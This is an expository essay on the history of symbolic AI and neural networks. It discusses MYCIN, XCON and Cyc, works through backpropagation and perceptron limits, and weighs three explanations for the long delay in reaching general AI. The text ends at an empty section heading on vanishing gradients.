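# Neural networks, symbolic AI and the long delay in building general AI

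## The two approaches and the three explanations of the delay

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as diagnosing an illness, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and two camps soon formed. One wrote down knowledge as explicit rules, and the other trained networks of simple units on examples. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, each camp thought it was on the path to general AI.

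General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though the exact standard varies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* emphasizes reasoning and transferring knowledge between situations as well as humans do. A system might meet the first standard but not the second if it matched the adult on a long list of tests but did badly on a problem unlike any of them.

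### Symbolic AI

A symbolic program stores facts and rules as explicit symbols, usually written by people, and reasons by applying the rules to the facts. A good example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It had two main parts, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls the knowledge base (the rules) and the inference engine (the procedure that chains them together). Here are three of its rules, slightly shortened. Rule 27 comes from MIT lecture slides and the other two from Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*.

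- Rule 27: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is bacteroides.
- Rule 60: if the organism is bacteroides, then choose among clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).
- Rule 145: if the patient has meningitis, and the drug under consideration is clindamycin, erythromycin or one of three others, then it is definite (1) that the drug is not a candidate.

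Suppose the laboratory reports a gram-negative, anaerobic rod and the patient has meningitis. Rule 27 points to bacteroides, rule 60 lists five drugs, rule 145 removes clindamycin and erythromycin, and chloramphenicol is first among those left. The full program considered more than this before it recommended anything. The numbers are certainty factors, on a scale from −1 to +1. MYCIN mostly ran such chains backwards. It started from the goal, found rules relevant to it, and then looked for the facts those rules needed, asking the doctor questions along the way.

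A doctor can read such a chain and dispute any step in it. But somebody has to write every rule. MYCIN, which covered only one area of medicine, had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, gave the boldest reason to expect symbolic AI to lead to general intelligence. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, change and destroy expressions. Expressions can stand for objects or for processes that the machine can carry out. Their physical symbol system hypothesis reads: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence (sufficiency), and that anything that shows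 general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system (necessity). They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour of the same scope as human action, suited to the system's ends and surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. It is stronger than the familiar idea that a computer can carry out any computation someone can specify, because it concerns how an intelligent system must be organised inside. A neural network with general intelligence could count against the claim that symbols are necessary, but not automatically, since a defender could still examine the network and report finding symbols in it.

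### Neural networks

The programmers of a neural network write no medical rules. They write a procedure for learning from examples. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on such networks, explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that the procedure takes rather few lines of code. Programmers don't enter the trillions of connection strengths by hand, because the procedure sets them using the examples.

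Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds up the results and passes the sum z through a fixed curve. The early networks often used the sigmoid, y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1 and appears in Hinton's *Learning distributed representations of concepts*. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A measure of error, such as the simple E = ½(y − t)², compares the network's final output y with the right answer t.

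Learning means changing the weights so that E falls. Take the smallest possible case, one unit with one weight. Let the input be x = 2, the weight w = 0.5 and the right answer t = 1. The sum is z = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the output is y = 0.731 and the error is 0.0362. The gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, is a product of three simpler rates:

∂E/∂w = (y − t) × y(1 − y) × x = (−0.269) × 0.197 × 2 = −0.106

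The minus sign means that the error falls as the weight rises, so the weight should go up. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size the programmer chooses. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.106 = 0.606. The unit's output is then 0.771 and its error is 0.0263, about a quarter less than before the step.

A weight further back is harder to correct, because it affects the error only by way of everything that comes after it. Suppose that the input x passes through a weight w₁ to a hidden unit with output h, and that h passes through a weight w₂ to the output y. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the rates along the path:

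∂E/∂w₂ = δ₂ × h, where δ₂ = (y − t) × y(1 − y)

∂E/∂w₁ = δ₁ × x, where δ₁ = δ₂ × w₂ × h(1 − h)

The calculation of δ₁ reuses δ₂. Backpropagation works from the last layer to the first in this way, so each layer's gradients take little computation once those of the layer after it are known. (Where a hidden unit feeds several others, its δ adds up a contribution from each.) One pass forwards and one pass backwards give the gradient for every weight in the network. Without backpropagation, one would have to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and run the whole network again after each change, which is impractical with a million weights. The paper by Hinton and his colleagues made the idea popular, though, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out, they did not discover it.

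Large language models are trained by the same procedure. The network, in most cases a transformer (a design that dates from 2017), takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or a piece of one, that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 1.61 if that probability was 0.2 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Backpropagation and gradient descent then adjust the weights repeatedly on an enormous quantity of text. To produce text, the program picks a token from the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers afterwards train the model further on ratings of its answers and by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward on set tasks, and then freeze the weights. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the publication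 Transformer, describes these stages. According to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity, today's language models train with the same backpropagation algorithm that Hinton and others worked on decades earlier.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who tell this story often conflate two claims. The comparative claim is that trained networks are a better route to general AI than hand-built symbolic systems. The difficulty claim is about why success took so long, whichever route was better.

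Hinton says with little qualification that neural networks were the better approach. He told WBUR that most researchers in his early years took logic, not biology, as the right model for intelligence, and that they were wrong. He told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that the Nobel Prize meant "we were right". Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues more generally that learning and search with more computing power beat built-in human knowledge. But choosing the right approach was not enough to make the networks work. Hinton began working on them in 1972, and he admitted in an interview for the University of Edinburgh that for a long time they did not work very well.

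Evidence that neural networks are the better method is not evidence that they suffice for general AI, and the reverse is also true. Networks might beat hand-written rules at every task anyone tries and still fall short of general AI. They might also suffice for general AI even though a mixture of the two methods would have achieved it sooner. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success" and also warns, without contradiction, that their progress may yet stall.

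The comparative claim also needs more careful wording than it usually gets. Goel argues in *Looking back, looking ahead* that the labels are misleading. The symbolic camp is committed to using knowledge in reasoning and learning, with modest amounts of data, and usually does so with symbols. The network camp is committed to learning associations from a great deal of data with little or no prior knowledge. Yet engineers put knowledge into networks too, for instance by designing one to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and the Go program AlphaGo combined its networks with an explicit search through a tree of moves. The claim is therefore defensible if it concerns where most of a system's ability comes from, rather than the total absence of symbols.

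### Three explanations of the delay

All the explanations predict decades of failure, so we can't use the failure alone to choose between them. Brooks thinks that long delays are normal in any case. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for 57 years before the separate condenser made them much more efficient. This example fits two of the explanations, because steam was the right approach all along but also lacked an idea it needed.

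**The prerequisites explanation** is that neural networks were the right route from the start and lacked computing power, data and a few training techniques. Hinton is its best-known holder. A slide in his lecture *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (the Rutgers copy of the slides) lists what was really wrong with backpropagation in 1986. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow; researchers set the starting weights in a stupid way; and they used the wrong non-linearity, meaning the curve inside each unit. (Later networks mostly replaced the sigmoid with max(0, z), which makes deep networks far easier to train.)

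Two of those four items are methods, not resources, so the explanation is only interesting if the list of techniques stays short and the techniques stay modest. If 1980s networks do well with modern data and hardware, that is strong evidence for the explanation, and so is steady progress towards general AI with no change of method. If the old networks still do poorly with modern resources, that counts against it. The phrase "right from the start" also involves some hindsight. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983, writes that the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and that nobody grasped it until much later.

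**The missing-method explanation** is that general AI is possible but needs some idea that current methods lack. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, holds it. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) he calls today's systems helpless in the physical world and rejects the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. His candidate for the missing piece is a world model: a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, predicts the state that would follow, and so can plan. LeCun wants to learn such models from video, audio and other sources besides text, so his disagreement with Hinton is not a vote for hand-written rules. (Others, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among them, do think that symbols are what is missing.)

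If LeCun is right, predicting the consequences of actions should stay poor as developers add text and computing power, and should improve sharply when they change the design. If ordinary language models gain the ability simply by growing, he is wrong. People don't agree on how big a change must be to count as a new idea, so supporters of either explanation can look back at a successful change and call it a minor technique or the missing insight, whichever suits their case. The test is fair only if people name the missing ability, and the kind of change it needs, beforehand, as LeCun does. He also accepts that resources mattered in the past. In an earlier interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that his multilayer networks worked very well given very fast machines and very large datasets, which had only recently become available. One can accept the prerequisites explanation for the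 decades before 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest, and the missing-method explanation for what remains.

**The barrier explanation** is that no trained network can reach general intelligence or, in a wider version, that no computer can. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the wider version in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in a natural and social environment. They conclude that no program can reproduce what such a system does.

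The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chance. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. Yet almost every player heads towards ruin, losing about 5% a round in the long run, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. They hold that human life is also non-ergodic, so past data are not a safe guide to it. Machine learning's guarantees assume that the cases a system handles in use come from the same distribution as its training examples.

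But the gamble does not show this. Its two multipliers never change, and a learner could work out both the multipliers and the ruin they lead to from a modest number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. So non-ergodicity alone does not block learning, and the argument needs a further premise, that the world changes in ways no trained system could ever follow. They also insist that human brains respond adequately to such processes without any preparation. So at least one physical system can do this, presumably without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings.

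The usual objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reply that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could obtain. This is a strong reply to a plan for copying a brain, but general AI requires only that a machine match what a brain can do. Newell and Simon similarly wrote that we recognise intelligent action by its effects, whoever or whatever performs it. Current neural networks borrow the idea of adjustable connections from biology, but their weights are found by training, not by measuring neurons. The barrier explanation therefore requires a reason why no training procedure could find good enough weights, and the impossibility of fully describing a brain does not provide one.

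Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is new, constantly renewed and hard to optimise for, because they cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training. Taken literally, this is easy to refute. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ twenty-token sequences, and even the small fraction that make sense must far outnumber those in any training set, so language models routinely handle sequences they have not seen. The prediction has to concern some deeper kind of novelty. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that models still score, though less well, on tests designed to keep out leaked answers, and that a flawed test proves nothing about impossibility.

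A valid proof would support the existence of a barrier if it applied to the kind of behaviour people actually show. One published paper claimed to prove that learning general AI from data is computationally intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in that proof. The proof allows any distribution of situations and behaviours that a computer can sample efficiently, but human behaviour may be far more orderly than an arbitrary distribution of this kind. Finding the gap does not prove that general AI is possible. Repeated failures to build it would make a barrier more believable if they persisted through many designs and large increases in resources, though they would not prove that one exists. A single machine with general intelligence would refute the wider version of the barrier claim.

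## What happened when knowledge was written by hand

Anyone who argues that trained networks are the better route has to explain what went wrong with symbolic methods, which dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s. Three systems are especially useful for this because people recorded what went into each and what came out: MYCIN, which gave medical advice; XCON, which configured computers; and Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense.

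### MYCIN, XCON and Cyc

MYCIN did its narrow job well. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test on ten cases of meningitis. LIMSWiki describes ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treating physician's, and those of seven other physicians and a senior medical student. Eight specialists judged them without knowing which came from MYCIN or from whom the others came. An earlier, unblinded study had been hard to interpret, according to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, because the judges might have been biased and the experts disagreed about the best treatment. In the blinded test, the judges rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. With eight judges and ten cases, that is 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 for MYCIN and 50 for the best faculty member. The two were effectively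 tied, which is a remarkable result for a program of a few hundred rules.

Even so, MYCIN was never used routinely in hospitals, as its builders had hoped it would be. KubeDojo's *Rules, Experts, and the Knowledge Bottleneck* dates the retirement of its knowledge base to 1978, a year before the evaluation appeared. One practical obstacle was that a doctor had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions. MYCIN also had a deeper weakness. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that programs like it concentrate on a single task, and that their rules often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. The evaluation's ten meningitis cases could not show how such a program would treat a patient whose illness lay outside its rules.

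XCON, at first called R1, made money. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from about 400 components for a VAX-11/780 computer, so most orders were one of a kind, and somebody had to check that each was complete and that the parts would fit together. Digital had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott built XCON as a rule-based program instead, as he describes in *The Formative Years* (1981). The first version took about three man-months, had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, because special situations turned out to need twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980. The whole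 effort had taken less than a man-year.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. But the number of rules kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years, about half of which changed every year. That is at least sixty changes a week to a program that only configured one company's computers. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to modify that Digital designed a new rule language and began writing a successor.

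Douglas Lenat thought that expert programs were brittle because they lacked the common sense that every human expert takes for granted. In 1984 he started Cyc to write it all down. Lenat (1995) gives examples. You have to be awake to eat. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc's staff found such facts by reading ordinary prose and asking what the writer had assumed. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head is the horse's, so the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns do not. They then generalised this as far as they could, to the rules that animals have heads and that anything with a head normally has just one. A good generalisation could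 save a lot of typing. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of 100 million rules. The staff instead wrote one rule, which made Cyc assume that two groups in the Linnaean classification have no members in common unless one is a branch of the other.

Cyc still took four decades and 2,000 person-years. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts its size at about 30 million assertions and its cost at $200 million, or less than seven dollars an assertion. Lenat planned for Cyc, once it knew enough, to learn the rest by reading and eventually by doing its own experiments. He repeatedly predicted this breakthrough, but it never came. Cyc did eventually go on the market, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports,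 for instance, that it flagged a potential case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. For each new customer, though, staff still interviewed the experts and put what they learned into Cyc, much as McDermott had done at Digital.

### Why the hand-written systems stopped growing

A program that doesn't know which step to take next has to try the alternatives, and with b choices at each step there are b^d different sequences of d steps. McDermott estimated that configuring a computer took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. At three choices per step, ten steps give 59,049 sequences, twenty give about 3.5 billion, and the full thousand give 3^1000, or roughly 10^477, which no computer could ever work through. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a million times faster gets only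 12 or 13 steps further in the same time (3^12.6 is about a million).

The mathematician James Lighthill gave a central place to the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger, in his 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought one general reason was that they had failed to account for this explosion. Methods that did well on toy problems broke down on larger ones unless people supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. Deep cuts in British funding for AI followed.

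XCON illustrates Lighthill's point about knowledge. McDermott had expected the program to propose partial configurations, test them and go back when one failed. He found that with enough rules it could recognise the right thing to do at each step and never had to go back. About a thousand decisions replaced a search through 10^477 sequences. Knowledge can substitute for search, but somebody has to provide it.

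Cyc had far more knowledge than XCON, and the explosion returned in another form because facts combine with one another. Lenat and Marcus say that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps trillions of trillions. A general theorem prover, a program that derives whatever follows from a set of statements, could in principle answer any question put to it, but Cyc's ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. About ten years before the 2023 paper, Lenat's team quietly switched it off. Lenat called it an "attractive but useless nuisance" and noted that the only effect of switching it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

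Cyc instead used more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stored in advance which places were inside which others, even indirectly, so that Cyc could look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another applied the quadratic formula. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its long chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided it. The staff often used the answers to write another reasoner. People therefore had to give Cyc ways to reason quickly as well as facts, and neither job had an obvious end.

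AI researchers call the difficulty of getting knowledge out of people the knowledge-acquisition problem. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, described an expert's rules of thumb as "mostly private, little-discussed rules of good judgment" (quoted in National Bureau of Standards, 1982). McDermott's account explains why these rules come out so slowly. He showed experts the program's configurations, and when one of them found a fault, they discussed it. The discussion usually brought up several more rules, related to the fault only because the expert associated them with the same situation. The experts had no reason to think of these rules until a case came up. Nobody could say in advance how many were left, and McDermott's guess of "half" was badly wrong.

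Rules written by hand also need maintenance, even after the experts have said all they know. Digital kept changing its products. The rules also affected one another. When two rules applied and one used all the information the other did and more, the interpreter preferred the more specific one, so a new rule for a special case could override an old rule that nobody had changed. At 750 rules this was convenient, and McDermott says that adding knowledge was straightforward. But 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs. Most of those pairs never compete, but a programmer who changes a rule needs to know which ones do.

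Interviews are no help with some skills. An engineer can eventually explain where a circuit board should go, but people who recognise a cat at a glance can't say how they do it. Lenat and Marcus, who are as committed to explicit knowledge as anyone, allow that it may be impossible to express, even in English, what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Learning from examples has its clearest advantage here, because people training a network only have to say which pictures contain cats, which they can do without knowing how they recognise them.

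A related worry is what the symbols mean. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, takes the statement that every cat is a mammal and replaces "cat" with g0537 and "mammal" with g0083. The program makes the same deductions as before, since the English words were there only for human readers. Something has to connect the symbols to actual cats, and in most symbolic systems a person does it. MYCIN reasoned from the fact that a bacterium was rod-shaped, but a technician had to identify the shape under a microscope. Symbols can still be useful, but a complete system also needs perception, which nobody could write down as rules.

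### Speech, translation, vision, chess and Go

In speech and translation, statistical methods replaced hand-written knowledge well before neural networks took over. The case for knowledge had looked overwhelming. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a standard classroom pair, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The sentences look alike, and only a reader who knows that fruit flies exist and time flies don't can tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge.

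Fred Jelinek's group at IBM built a speech recognition system without most of the hand-written knowledge. Their hidden Markov model treated the words as a hidden sequence and the sound as evidence about them. It weighed how well each candidate word fitted the sound and how often that word followed the previous one in a large body of text. If "two" and "too" fitted the sound equally well and the previous word was "these", the model chose "two" because "these two" is more common than "these too". Most of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

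IBM applied the same kind of statistics to machine translation in the late 1980s, with equally striking results. By about 1992, statistical parsing had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. Neural networks replaced these statistical models only in the 2010s.

Early computer vision programs looked for edges, or for "generalised cylinders", simple tube-like solids from which a programmer could build up the shape of an object. Later ones used SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing small patches of an image so that a patch gets much the same description when the picture is enlarged or rotated. Networks that learned their own features displaced these methods after one such network, AlexNet, won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. Unlike rule-based programs such as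 MYCIN, the systems it beat already used learning to get from SIFT features to labels, but AlexNet learned the features too.

In chess, by contrast, a classic symbolic technique succeeded. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ using search, which Newell and Simon had put at the centre of their account of problem-solving. At its peak Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, or 36 billion in three minutes. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so that is enough to follow every line for nearly seven moves, counting each player's moves separately, and up to twice as far if the program skips lines that cannot affect its decision. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, so the same number of positions covers only between four and five moves. Nor could anyone write a good formula for judging a Go position.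 These two problems explain much of why computers took almost twenty years longer to beat the best Go players.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, whose networks learned to judge positions partly by self-play, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned each by playing against itself. Conventional chess programs then moved in the same direction. Stockfish, one of the strongest, added a small neural network for judging positions in 2020 and later dropped its hand-written evaluation. Chess and Go programs still search through possible moves, but they no longer rely on human advice about which positions are good.

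### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from four of these fields (chess, Go, speech and vision) that general methods that make use of computing power are "ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they build in what they know. Sutton says this always helps at first and is personally satisfying, but in the long run the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach.

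Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use almost unlimited computation, though people often cite the essay as if it were about neural networks. Neither Deep Blue's search nor the hidden Markov models used a neural network. If we add translation to his list, methods other than neural networks were the first to beat hand-written knowledge in three of the five fields. The essay is therefore good support for one half of the comparative claim, that writing knowledge by hand is a poor route. It supports the other half, that neural networks are the best of the alternatives, only when we also consider what happened later.

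Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that AI still relies on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. One of his examples is convolution, the design that lets a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Sutton himself mentions it as one of the few notions that survive in modern vision systems. People also choose the architecture, the training procedure and the data. In one well-known case, a network read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. A person wouldn't, because stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to work out an object's real colour from the pixels. Brooks says that collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach it this builds in knowledge just as much as writing it directly would. He wants to count everything a solution requires, including the ingenuity and the energy.

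Brooks is right that people still do a lot of the work, but their work now applies to more problems than it used to. The same convolutional design can be used to recognise cats, tumours and street signs, while a rule about fitting modules into a VAX was of little use for anything else. Labelling is closer to the old way of working, since people supply the labels one at a time. So are the human ratings that companies use to adjust language models, a newer example from a reassessment of Sutton at Econlib, an economics website. But the raters don't have to state the principle behind their ratings, and that was the step where the interviews failed. Brooks also warned that the rising cost of training was not sustainable. So far companies have been willing to pay it, and Econlib puts private investment in AI in the United States at potentially more than $100 billion a year.

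The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks that Sutton's examples are selective. Nobody uses deep learning to make a pocket calculator or an operating system; people write those by hand, in the classic symbolic way. Better algorithms, which came from human understanding, have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large whole numbers. Nielsen rejects the objection that calculators aren't AI, because it defines AI as whatever symbolic methods do badly, which guarantees that they fail at it. The history of expert systems partly supports him. Communications of the ACM recounts that after the expert systems boom collapsed, companies kept encoding rules to automate complex processes and called it "business logic". Sutton's essay also doesn't mention XCON, an expert system that saved Digital millions.

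As a law about all computing, the Bitter Lesson fails on Nielsen's examples. But a calculator carries out a procedure that somebody can specify completely, while general AI has to deal with tasks for which nobody has such a specification, like the ones in Sutton's list. The selection is much less of a problem for those tasks.

Nielsen has two other objections that are harder to answer. The first is that Sutton tells the chess story as a defeat for human knowledge, yet Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of them from chess experts. One adjusted the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture another pawn, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. The second is that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the hardware of 1997,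 though he admits he has no evidence. If so, chess programmers of the time were right to write down expert knowledge. The better method can depend on the date, so it is hard to argue that the symbolic camp was simply wrong all along.

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" argues instead that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its day, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which succeeded only after a long delay. They need enormous numbers of multiplications that can run in parallel. Ordinary processors were bad at this, but graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at it. On this view, the available chips held neural networks back for decades, and today's chips may be holding back another approach.

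Hardware luck explains the timing of neural networks' success quite well, but it is a weaker excuse for symbolic AI. Symbolic programs sometimes had very suitable hardware. In the 1980s companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, and Deep Blue had its own chips. Better chips also would not have helped researchers get rules from experts any sooner, and they would have done little for a search in which a millionfold increase in speed adds only a dozen steps.

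### What the history can prove

Nobody has compared the two methods by giving two teams the same money, machines and time, and having one write rules while the other trained networks. When networks overtook expert systems, they had better chips and far more data than expert systems ever had, and soon far more money. Cyc spent $200 million over four decades, a tiny fraction of what companies now spend on networks in a single year. So we can learn rather little about the methods from the fact that networks succeeded and Cyc didn't.

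Changes within each project are better evidence because they show what extra effort achieved. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell because the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting grew longer. Cyc evidently lacked more than money. XCON also became harder and harder to change as its number of rules grew eightfold. In contrast, IBM's speech group built a better system by using more text and computing time. These observations don't need a control group, but they come from only a few projects, and in Cyc's case from people with strong reasons to present it favourably.

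MYCIN and XCON also show, in symbolic AI's favour, that hand-written rules can match specialists in a narrow field with modest resources. The attempt to extend this to everything failed, but Cyc is the only example on anything like the necessary scale. Because Cyc's knowledge was both symbolic and hand-written, we cannot tell from its failure which of the two was responsible. The work of interviewing, encoding and revising comes from writing the knowledge by hand. A symbolic system that learned its own rules from data would avoid most of that work, though it would still face the combinatorial explosion, and none of the projects described here tried to build one on the scale of Cyc.

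## Why neural networks did not work well before 2012

Neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI, but for most of their history they worked well on only a few tasks. A network with one layer of weights could not represent some very simple functions. Networks with many layers learned far too slowly. Labelled examples were scarce, and computers were slow. Researchers met these obstacles in roughly that order and overcame the last two only around 2010.

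### What a single layer cannot do

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its simplest form has one layer of weights and cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Draw the four possible inputs as the corners of a square. The perceptron outputs 1 wherever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and the edge of that region is a straight line. For XOR, the line would have to put (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Each pair forms a diagonal of the square. If both ends of a diagonal are on one side of a line, so is everything between them, including the centre of the square. The centre would therefore have to be on both sides at once. The algebra gives the same result:

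- (0,0) requires b ≤ 0
- (1,1) requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0
- (0,1) requires w₂ + b > 0
- (1,0) requires w₁ + b > 0

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is on (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and another outputs 1 if both are on (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). The output unit subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. It was harder to get a machine to find such weights for itself.

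In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a machine in which a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to part of the input, feeds a single trainable unit. They proved that such a machine cannot compute parity (whether the number of inputs that are on is odd) unless at least one detector is connected to all n inputs. People often describe this result as a proof that neural networks can't compute XOR, which is parity with two inputs, but the machine Minsky and Papert studied was stronger than that description implies.

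To prove this, suppose a machine with n inputs computes parity and its detectors each depend on at most k inputs. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change how many are on, so the machine's total must still give the right answer when averaged over all shufflings. That average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of inputs that are on. It must be positive when m is odd and not when m is even, so it crosses zero n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most k can cross zero at most k times, so k must be at least n.

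Minsky and Papert did not prove any such limit for networks with several trainable layers, and offered only an intuitive judgement that adding layers would lead nowhere. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, complains that others had already solved the problem. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a working method for training networks with many layers in 1965. Soon afterwards, Shun-Ichi Amari and his student used gradient descent to train a five-layer network, with two trainable layers, on classes that no straight boundary separates. Minsky and Papert's book may well have discouraged people, but its proofs did not rule out the networks that work today.

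Backpropagation eventually became the standard way to train the hidden layers. Schmidhuber traces the method to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and its proposed use in neural networks to Paul Werbos in 1982. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their famous experiments with it in 1986, when computing was about a thousand times cheaper than in 1970. Backpropagation relies on measuring how a unit's output responds to a small change in its input. This measurement isn't useful for Rosenblatt's unit, whose output is flat except at one sudden jump, so researchers replaced the jump with the smooth sigmoid curve.

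### Vanishing gradients

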